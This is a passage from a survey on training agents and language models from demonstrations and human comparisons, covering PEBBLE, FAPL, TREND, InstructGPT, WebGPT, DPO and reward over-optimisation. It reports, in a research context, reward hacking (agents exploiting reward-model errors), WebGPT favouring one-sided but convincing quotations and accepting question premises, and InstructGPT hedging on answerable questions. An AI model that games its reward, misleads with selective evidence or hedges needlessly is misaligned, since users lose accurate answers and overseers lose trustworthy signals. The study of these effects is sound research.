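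This is even harder for robots that choose actions many times a second. A slightly wrong joint movement usually barely affects the final result, because the next movement can correct it. The gap $\Delta$ is then tiny, and the number of questions grows with $1/\Delta^2$. AURORAE seems better suited to tasks with a few important decisions, such as which object to pick up next. Sekhari and colleagues report no experiments and leave practical versions for future work.

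### The sequence that neither proof covers

BRIDGE's proof covers demonstrations followed by comparisons, including the choice of what to compare, but not when to stop asking. AURORAE's proof covers comparisons and the decision whether to ask, but its learner starts with no demonstrations. Neither proof therefore shows how many questions a learner needs after a given number of demonstrations, which someone would need to know to divide an expert's time between demonstrating and answering questions.

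One way to combine them would be to use demonstrations to remove some of AURORA's preference functions before the first question. If an expert grips a cup by the handle, the learner could discard functions that rate the handle as clearly worse than the rim. It would then identify the best action sooner and ask fewer questions. But this assumes that the expert takes the best available action, and AURORAE can surpass an expert only where the expert doesn't. A combined algorithm would have to treat demonstrations as uncertain evidence, as DemPref does, and its proof would have to account for how reliable the demonstrations are.

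*Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies how to identify the best policy from unreliable comparisons of trajectories. This goal suits systems that finish training before anyone uses them, because only the final policy matters, not the attempts made during training. It is also closer to what the BRIDGE experiments measured. Two other 2026 papers, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* and *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, study single-round problems and cite AURORA.

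## Simulated bodies and a navigating robot: chosen comparisons with neural reward models

DemPref could keep a probability distribution over its three or four weights. A neural reward model has far too many weights for that, so the learner has to use a rough estimate of the model's uncertainty. In the Atari experiments, choosing questions by one such estimate worked no better than choosing at random. Researchers have since tried again with simulated walking bodies, robot arms and a robot that moves among pedestrians, with better but uneven results.

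### Two ways to measure a network's uncertainty

Ensemble disagreement, the rule used in the 2017 system, picks the pairs of clips on which several reward models' predictions vary most. Predictive entropy needs only one reward model and picks the pairs for which its prediction is closest to 50 per cent.

These rules can choose different questions. Suppose three networks score two pairs of clips of a four-legged body. In pair A, the body walks slowly in one clip and tumbles forward quickly in the other. In pair B, it stands almost still in both clips.

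| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| First clip's score minus the second's, for each network | 2.2, 1.4, −2.2 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 |
| Predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip | 90%, 80%, 10% | 55%, 50%, 45% |
| Variance of the three predictions | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| Entropy of the first network's prediction | 0.47 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Information gain | 0.42 bits | 0.005 bits |

Disagreement selects pair A, where either answer will contradict at least one network's prediction. Whichever network is used to compute the entropy, entropy selects pair B, even though the answer would teach the learner almost nothing.

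The last row uses DemPref's formula for information gain, with the three networks in place of sampled weights. *Beyond Labels* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to avoid questions whose answers are hard to predict only because people answer inconsistently.

### PEBBLE: exploration instead of demonstrations

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tested both rules in a system that uses no demonstrations, because they considered good ones too expensive to obtain. Their policy spends its first 10,000 steps exploring, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

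$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s$ among those the agent has already visited. The agent earns more reward for an unusual posture than for one that resembles many earlier ones. As a result, the first clips a person sees show a variety of movements instead of random twitching.

The program then requests comparisons at regular intervals and uses them to update an ensemble of three reward models. After each update, it recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience, so the policy can keep learning from old attempts. In tests with a four-legged body, this relabelling improved performance considerably, and exploration improved it further.

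With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well on three walking and running tasks as an agent trained on the true reward. A program answered the comparisons. Tasks for a simulated robot arm needed far more, with budgets of up to 50,000. A person taking three to five seconds per comparison would need 42 to 69 hours to answer 50,000.

The researchers also gave feedback themselves, for at most an hour per task. They used 50 comparisons to teach a one-legged body to do a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged one to wave a leg. They used another 200 to teach a two-legged body to walk naturally. Training on the benchmark's own reward had already produced a walk on one leg that earned the maximum score.

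### Where chosen questions beat random ones

Disagreement and entropy both did better than random selection on Quadruped, a four-legged body, but neither beat it on two easier tasks, Walker and Cheetah. With the robot arm, the choice of rule made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window, but the uncertainty rules generally did better on the other four tasks.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared six selection rules on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 questions. Disagreement and entropy again performed best. A rule that spread the questions over as many different situations as possible did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. The comparison covered only Quadruped, where the PEBBLE experiments had already found an advantage, so it adds little evidence about other tasks.

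The uncertainty rules selected more pairs that the simulated teacher labeled equal, as the example with pair B would suggest. The agents still learned more from the questions these rules chose than from random ones. An "equal" answer can be useful when the networks predicted something else. For pair A, it would show that the first and third networks are both too confident.

A likely reason for the lack of benefit on easy tasks is that random questions already teach the reward model enough. The rules may instead target the wrong kind of uncertainty. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that questions should help the learner find a good policy rather than reduce the reward model's error everywhere. He reports that his method significantly outperformed earlier ones in simulations, including a driving task and tasks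 with simulated bodies. Myers and colleagues applied a similar principle to questions asked while a robot works.

### FAPL: a robot that moves through a crowd

*Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) presents FAPL, a system that combines demonstrations, exploration and chosen comparisons. Its robot has to reach a goal without bumping into people or making them uncomfortable. Earlier systems used a hand-written reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, and a small penalty for coming within 20 cm of someone. That reward leaves out other things that bother people, such as sudden stops.

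FAPL learns in four steps:

1. The researchers steer a simulated robot with a keyboard through 500 runs, and the program stores the states and actions.
2. The policy explores for 3,000 episodes, using a reward for unfamiliar states like PEBBLE's, and the program stores this experience too.
3. The program uses entropy to select pairs of clips from the store, and a person picks the better clip in each pair.
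4. The program updates the reward model and recalculates the rewards for everything in the store. The policy then trains on this experience. Steps 3 and 4 continue until people have made 1,500 comparisons.

Ten students and professionals in robotics provided the comparisons. Each clip lasted about 15 seconds, so watching 1,500 pairs takes more than six hours even if both clips play at the same time.

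FAPL uses demonstrations but does not train its policy to imitate them. The expert's runs enter the store without rewards, and people judge them the same way they judge the robot's own attempts. A clip of bad expert driving can therefore lose a comparison, and the reward model learns to score that kind of driving lower. The Atari system had no such protection against poor demonstrations. The disadvantage is that FAPL doesn't start with a competent policy. For about the first 3,000 training episodes, it did worse than APL, a version with neither demonstrations nor exploration.

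Wang and colleagues tested FAPL against APL and four earlier methods, using 500 new scenarios for each crowd size. The table shows the share of time the robot spent within 30 cm of a person and how long it took to reach the goal. SARL, which used the hand-written reward, had the lowest discomfort of the earlier methods listed.

| People in the crowd | SARL | APL | FAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.7%, 27.3 s | 2.9%, 24.2 s | 1.8%, 25.3 s |
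| 10 | 17.2%, 32.5 s | 4.3%, 28.7 s | 2.5%, 30.1 s |
| 15 | 25.1%, 38.7 s | 6.1%, 31.9 s | 4.8%, 34.1 s |

The comparison with SARL is somewhat unfair. SARL's reward penalised only distances under 20 cm, so passing someone at 25 cm carried no penalty in training but counted as discomfort in the test. APL is a better baseline because it used the same number of comparisons as FAPL. FAPL reduced the share of time spent too close to people by one to two percentage points compared with APL, but took one to two seconds longer to reach the goal.

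Ten people then walked around a real robot without knowing which policy controlled it. Those who spent more than two seconds within 60 cm of the robot rated FAPL as more comfortable and natural than APL and SARL. The others rated the three about equally for comfort. One participant liked that FAPL turned aside early to leave space, and another found the sudden stops of SARL and APL annoying. Some of these stops may have come from a safety rule that halted the robot whenever its policy output a turn of more than 90 degrees.

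These experiments can't show whether choosing the comparisons helped, because Wang and colleagues never trained FAPL on random ones. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of exploration, because APL lacked both and Wang and colleagues did not test a version with exploration alone, as in PEBBLE. Exploration might therefore account for most of FAPL's advantage over APL.

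### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

The perfect answers in most of the PEBBLE experiments are unrealistic, so Lee and colleagues designed five imperfect teachers for B-Pref:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it makes more errors when clips are close in reward |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, however clear the difference |
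| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns much reward |
| Equal | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |

The myopic teacher reduces the weight of each step by 10 per cent for every step that follows it, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65 per cent of the total weight.

PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. On Quadruped, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the perfect one. This may be because the perfect teacher names a winner even when the difference is tiny, and the reward model treats that answer as certain. Letting people decline or answer "equal" therefore seems worthwhile even if they never make mistakes.

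Lee and colleagues also tried the 2017 system's allowance for random answers. It helped very little with the mistake teacher on Walker, perhaps because the reward model still trains on the wrong answers.

### Filtering out wrong answers

More recent methods try to identify the wrong answers. *Preference VLM* (2025) explains that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. Early in training, an answer that strongly contradicts a network's prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong.

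*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea with three reward models. Each model calculates its loss on a batch of answers and passes the 60 per cent with the smallest losses to the next model for training, with the third model passing its selection to the first.

Suppose a person correctly prefers the second clip in pair A, and the losses for the three networks are 2.3, 1.6 and 0.1. If each network filtered its own training data, the first would probably discard this answer and keep its mistake. In TREND, the third network can pass the answer to the first, which then learns from it. When Huang and colleagues made 40 per cent of the answers wrong in a hammering task, this filter raised the share of correct answers in the training data from 60 to about 80 per cent. Networks that filtered their own data did worse at the task.

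Filtering partly conflicts with active querying. A good question has an answer that the networks can't yet predict, but the filter is more likely to reject answers that contradict the networks' predictions, so it can discard some of the most informative answers along with the mistakes.

TREND also shows more clearly what demonstrations contribute. It replaces PEBBLE's exploration with behavioural cloning from one to three demonstrations, and keeps training the policy on them later. It selects comparisons by ensemble disagreement, so it combines demonstrations, preferences and chosen questions. Unlike FAPL, it starts by imitating the expert.

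On a button-pressing task with 40 per cent wrong answers, PEBBLE failed completely. Adding one demonstration helped somewhat, adding only the filter raised the success rate to about 40 per cent, and adding both raised it to about 90 per cent. This is good evidence that even one demonstration can help when the comparisons are unreliable, but it comes from a single simulated task with an extreme error rate. The benefit may be much smaller when fewer answers are wrong.

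Huang and colleagues also used answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model. When the task was opening a drawer, 36 per cent of its answers were wrong, but TREND still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. TREND struggled on two other tasks, where up to 50 per cent of the answers were wrong. A filter can't recover the correct preferences at a 50 per cent error rate, because the answers are no better than chance.

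### Which answers are wrong

Most tests of these filters reverse answers at random, but people are more likely to make mistakes on difficult pairs. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared several patterns of error using RIME, a 2024 method that keeps answers that are close to the reward model's predictions and reverses those that strongly contradict them. The table shows the average final reward when errors were random and when they affected the pairs to which the reward model gave the most similar scores.

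| Task | Errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker | On nearly equal scores | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah | On nearly equal scores | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Quadruped | Random | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| Quadruped | On nearly equal scores | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |

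Each average comes from five runs that varied widely, so the smaller differences are unreliable. But at a 30 per cent error rate, errors on pairs with nearly equal scores hurt performance much more than random errors in HalfCheetah, and the opposite seems true in Walker. Active querying by entropy selects these nearly equal pairs, so if people also find them hard to judge, the chosen questions will have a higher error rate than random ones.

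Errors do less harm when the clips really are similar. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model was wrong 46 per cent of the time, mostly about similar images. The agent still learned reasonably well, while an agent trained with the same rate of random errors failed. A reward model's scores can be a misleading measure of similarity, because two very different clips may have nearly equal scores if the model has not yet learned what separates them.

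Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter, including PEBBLE. RIME was the best of the four in 6 per cent of the HalfCheetah tests, 37 per cent of the Walker tests and 44 per cent of the Quadruped tests. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25 per cent of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result clearly counts against the filter.

Other methods do more than keep or reverse answers. *Preference VLM* uses a vision-language model for most comparisons and asks a person about some of the ones its filter can't classify, so the filter also helps choose the questions. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) proposes a way to learn reliably without identifying the wrong answers. It notes that existing filters need extra training or prior knowledge of what correct answers look like.

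### Labels from real people

The advantage of chosen questions has been harder to reproduce with human answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared choosing questions by disagreement with choosing them at random on 12 simulated control tasks. When a program answered the questions, results varied by task, and the paper's own method did much worse with chosen questions than with random ones on two tasks. When crowd workers answered, no method did better with chosen questions than with random ones. None learned to predict the human answers well, so the problem was not limited to selection. The paper suggests that the annotators may have had different preferences, which a single reward model could not represent.

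Human answers can also differ from the benchmark's reward in ways that B-Pref's teachers do not reproduce. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that people's choices contradicted the true reward in 55 and 60 per cent of comparisons in two datasets of a simulated hand moving a pen. Random guessing would produce about 50 per cent, so careless mistakes alone probably don't explain the result. The annotators may have judged the clips by something that the reward does not measure, as the Atari contractors did when they marked down clips in which the character died. A filter can't distinguish mistakes from answers that describe what people want better than the reward does.

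*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all but one of FAPL's, trains several reward models on the same comparisons and combines them differently for each trajectory. The paper reports better predictions and more reliable policies than with a single reward model on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. This approach can represent conflicting preferences, but someone still has to decide whose preferences the robot should follow when people disagree.

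## Language and instruction-following agents: demonstrations, then comparisons at scale

Comparisons are easier to arrange for a language model than for a robot, because the model can answer the same prompt several times without anyone having to reset a physical setup between attempts. Three projects from 2021 and 2022 show how demonstrations followed by human judgements became the standard way to train such models.

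*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model trained to answer questions by searching the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a family of models that carry out written instructions. Both teams worked at OpenAI and started from its GPT-3 models. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, describes agents trained to do what a person asks in a simulated house. None of the three teams chose which questions to ask people by how informative the answers would be, so their work includes only the first two stages, demonstrations and preferences.

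The table compares each full system with a version trained by imitation alone. If people saw no difference between two sets of answers, they would prefer each 50 per cent of the time.

| System | Demonstrations | Human judgements | Gain over imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | About 6,000 | About 21,500 comparisons | People preferred its answers 68% of the time |
| InstructGPT | Answers to about 13,000 prompts | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | People preferred its answers 73% of the time |
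| Simulated house | Recordings of people working in pairs | 5.1 million marks on 364,690 recordings | Success rate roughly doubled on a test of placing objects |

### InstructGPT: write, rank, reinforce

GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user asks. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more story assignments. They changed this in three steps:

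1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to reproduce them. This is behavioural cloning, which language-model researchers call supervised fine-tuning.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The cloned model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning raised the scores that the reward model gave to its answers. This step needed no new human labels.

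The reward model used the Bradley–Terry loss, as in the Atari experiments. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But pairs from the same ranking carry much of the same information. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking provides at most 18.5 bits, or about half a bit per pair. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

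People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. Even a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did better than GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Cloning accounted for part of this improvement, and the 73 per cent in the table measures only what the later steps added. Cloning and reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3, so human work was probably the scarcer resource.

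The comparisons came from about 40 contractors, who agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of four groups of contractors predicted those groups' choices 72 per cent of the time and a fifth group's choices 70 per cent of the time. The models had therefore learned more than the habits of particular contractors, although all the contractors came from the same few sources and followed the same instructions.

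Those instructions also had side effects. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges because they had told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model learned to reward it too.

### The penalty for leaving the imitation policy

In the third step, the policy $\pi$ maximises

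$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, \log \pi(z) \,\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the cloned policy. The logarithm grows as an answer becomes more likely under the new policy than under the cloned one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this. The last term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text $z$ from GPT-3's original training data.

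Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. A good answer scores 1.5, and the new policy makes it 20 times as likely as the cloned policy did. The penalty is $0.1 \times \log 20 = 0.3$, which leaves 1.2. A strange answer that exploits an error in the reward model scores 2.0, but the cloned policy would almost never write it. To produce it regularly, the new policy has to make it 22,000 times as likely. The penalty is then 1.0, which leaves 1.0, so the good answer has the higher total despite its lower score.

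The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The text-prediction term fixes a different problem, which is that reinforcement learning had made the model worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising $\beta$ lowered the reward considerably and still did not fully restore the results on two reading tests. Mixing in the original training text reversed the losses on both. Keeping the model close to the demonstrations protects against odd answers but doesn't preserve all of the model's earlier skills.

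### WebGPT: a browser that a model can operate

Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser. At each step, the model receives the question and part of a page, then issues a command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll, or quote a passage. After browsing, it writes an answer supported by the quotations it has collected. Demonstrations were necessary because GPT-3 could not otherwise issue valid commands or produce answers worth comparing.

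The researchers used the reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with a penalty like InstructGPT's. The other was best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. The cloned model answers the question, say, 64 times, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring answer. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the cloned model 68 per cent of the time, as in the table. They preferred the answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning 58 per cent of the time, and combining the two methods gave little extra benefit.

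The gain from best-of-64 came from extra computation as well as from comparisons, since the model had to answer each question 64 times. Nakano and colleagues also found that carefully tuning the imitation baseline closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. A paper that compares a well-tuned final system with a poorly tuned imitation baseline will therefore overstate how much comparisons add.

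The experiments also allow a rough estimate of how many demonstrations the comparisons replaced. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned policy's score by about 0.13 on the Bradley–Terry scale, equivalent to winning 53 per cent of comparisons against the earlier version. The best of 64 answers won 68 per cent against the cloned policy, a difference of 0.75 points. At that rate, imitation would need almost six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations, to match it. The trend would probably level off long before then, because copying people can't be expected to yield much better answers than theirs.

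People preferred the full system's answers to its demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time, although the system chose each answer from 64 attempts and the demonstrators had presumably written only one per question.

Comparisons also introduced a weakness. Raters judged factual claims by the quotations provided, so training rewarded quotations that looked convincing, even if they presented the evidence one-sidedly. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this when the model tended to accept whatever a question assumed.

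### A simulated house: marks on a single recording

In the simulated house used by Abramson and colleagues, one person spends five minutes asking questions and setting tasks for another player to carry out. Two sessions can involve different rooms, objects and requests, so it makes little sense to ask people which is better. Instead, the researchers had people watch one recording and mark the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. Viewers made about 14 marks per recording.

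Each mark becomes a comparison between two moments of the same recording. If the agent picks up the tissue roll it was asked to fetch, and the rater marks this as progress, the later moment counts as better than the earlier one. A network learns a utility $U$ for every moment so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts these judgements. The reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

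If the utility rises from 0.2 to 1.2 when the agent picks up the roll, the agent earns 1.0. If it then drops the roll and the utility returns to 0.2, it loses that 1.0. Because the rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one, the agent can't collect points by repeating the same small success, as the Atari agents did in their reward pits. This works only if the network assigns the original utility when the agent is back where it started.

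Training began with behavioural cloning from sessions between two people. The agent then practised with recorded requests, while the program replayed what the person who made each request had said and done. The agent could therefore practise without a live partner, but the recorded person could not answer a question or react to a misunderstanding. It continued to imitate the human recordings during this phase.

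On the object-placing test, more cloning no longer improved the agent, but reinforcement learning from the marks about doubled its success rate, so the experiment separates the two stages well. The resulting agent also outperformed a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters. In live sessions with people, it succeeded 89 per cent of the time, or 92 to 93 per cent of the human rate.

Abramson and colleagues trained other agents on exact, hand-written rewards for six simple tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly when people gave instructions in their own words. Human marks, by contrast, covered requests that no programmer had anticipated.

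Marking also worked in repeated rounds. In the tower-building task, people first marked 55,000 sessions with the cloned agent. The improved agent then took part in another 66,000 sessions, and the new marks produced an agent that scored higher than people on this task. But the method took a lot of labour. The main dataset alone contains about 30,000 hours of recorded sessions, not counting the time spent marking them. The gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving objects. Because raters mark what they see at the moment, an agent may also learn to avoid a step that looks like a mistake, even if it is the only way to reach the goal.

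### Direct preference optimisation: fitting the policy to the comparisons

InstructGPT's recipe requires a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning run that can be difficult to tune. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows how to train the policy on the comparisons directly. The method, usually shortened to DPO, keeps the cloned policy as its reference and works from the same penalised objective, without the text-prediction term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which has four steps:

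1. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

2. Solving this formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels out.
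4. The policy's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the reward in the loss for comparisons:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every text the model could write, so the method depends on $Z(x)$ cancelling out.

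Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, $\beta$ is 1, and the rewards are 1 and 0. The formula in step 1 gives the better answer a probability of 0.73. The log ratios are $\log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38$ and $\log(0.27/0.5) = -0.62$, and their difference is 1.0, the same as the difference in reward. The policy thus contains all the information about the reward that comparisons can provide. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the better answer would get a probability of 0.88, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the reference.

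*Direct Preference Optimization* reports results as good as or better than those of reinforcement learning with a reward model, with almost no tuning. The simpler method made training on comparisons accessible to many more groups. But in its basic form, the policy learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and, unlike in reinforcement learning, never has its new answers judged during training.

### When the measured reward rises and quality falls

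An agent trained on an imperfect reward model eventually raises its score while getting worse at what people wanted, which researchers call over-optimisation. Measuring this with people would require a huge number of judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then trained policies against the smaller models. They could score the policies with the gold model at any time.

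The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model continued to rise. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and fall to 0.8 when $d$ is 4. More comparisons and larger reward models raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing.

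Best-of-n sampling moves away from the starting policy very slowly as n grows. Its divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.2 for 64 answers and only 10 for 60,000. This may partly explain why WebGPT's best-of-64 did better than its reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues also note that their reward model had learned mainly from answers by cloned and best-of-n policies, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

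The starting policy limits over-optimisation for a similar reason. In the Atari experiments, a new agent trained from scratch on a frozen reward model learned to exploit it. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from cloned policies, so the reward model was probably most accurate for similar answers. Reinforcement learning started from a cloned policy, and the penalty discouraged the agent from moving far from it.

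But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending the training early would also do. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. If it holds more generally, the penalty can prevent a collapse, but only better comparisons or a better reward model can raise the peak gold score.

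Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 as the judge. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

Newer work has mostly added detail to this picture. Swamy found that freezing the reward model partway through training consistently lowered performance in simulated control tasks, in line with the Atari result. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. Such a law would help a designer decide how much more labelling is worth paying for.

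### Why a detour through a reward model might help

If DPO solves the same problem more simply, the reward model seems unnecessary, and perhaps even harmful. All the information about what people want is in their comparisons. A reward model can lose some of that information, and neither the model nor the new answers it scores can add to it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that DPO and training with a reward model lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, where optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same scoring functions.

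Their experiments gave a different result. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, they trained one policy with DPO on human comparisons. To train another, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, drew 25 summaries per post from the policy, and used the summaries with the highest and lowest rewards as new training pairs. Both policies used the DPO loss, the same starting point and the same number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained using the reward model won about 10 to 12 percentage points more of its comparisons. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already trained directly on the same human comparisons.

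Swamy and colleagues explain this by a gap between generating and verifying. It is easier to check that a path through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to produce such a path, which requires knowing the right turn at every junction. A policy trained with DPO has the harder problem because it must value every partial summary by how it might continue, while a reward model scores only finished ones. If a reward model can learn the simpler function from fewer comparisons, reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best under some simple reward.

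This explanation assumes that judging is simpler than generating for the task in question, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. The first assumption has some direct support, since reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as larger ones. The WebGPT results also fit it, because doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by only 0.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for doubling the number of comparisons.

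Besides the two-word summaries, Swamy and colleagues tried another task where they expected the advantage to disappear. They scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a reference text written by a person. A judge must know the reference text to score this way, and anyone who knows it can get a top score by copying it. As predicted, the reward model brought no improvement, although a second round of direct fitting raised the score slightly, which showed that the policy could still improve.

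They also tested other explanations. Almost tripling the number of prompts for the new pairs barely helped, so the benefit did not come simply from more training data. They acknowledge they can't rule out every other factor.

Several findings complicate the argument. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models led to better results. This could be because the standard was itself a large network, and copying it may be harder than judging a summary. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) reported no disadvantage from fitting the policy directly to comparisons, although Swamy and colleagues tuned DPO extensively and still found a gap. Their main evidence comes from a single task and one family of fairly small models, with another language model as the judge.

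Swamy's thesis gives another reason for caution: in simulated control tasks where the policy could request as many comparisons as it needed, a method without a reward model often matched or outperformed one with a reward model. The method rewards each attempt by how often it beats the policy's other recent attempts. It also handled groups whose combined preferences are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) by mixing the options instead of settling on one. This doesn't contradict the explanation, which predicts that the advantage disappears with unlimited data, but it suggests that a reward model is most useful when human judgements are scarce.

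### Open recipes in 2025 and 2026

Many groups now combine these methods. The Allen Institute for AI, or AI2, publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, which makes it possible to see each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages for several open models:

| Model | Stages after learning to predict text |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Imitation, DPO, reinforcement learning |
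| Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Think | Imitation, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Imitation, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage |

People contribute to these stages differently than they did to InstructGPT. For imitation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a mixture of existing instruction datasets and examples generated by a language model. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), one version contains 939,344 prompts, about 70 times as many as the contractors answered for InstructGPT. Developers now reuse a shared stock of human demonstrations and extend it with synthetic text.

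In the second stage, judgements need not come from people. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists preference tuning with Delta Learning for its Think model, a technique that takes answers from a stronger and a weaker language model and treats the stronger model's answer as better. Like the automatic labels in the Atari experiments, it could mislead the learner where its assumption is wrong, in this case on prompts that the weaker model answers better.

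The reinforcement learning stage has changed the most. In OLMo 2, a fixed rule replaces the learned reward model. The prompts include school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, and a program checks whether the model's answer is correct. People still had to write the problems and solutions, but nobody has to judge the model's attempts.

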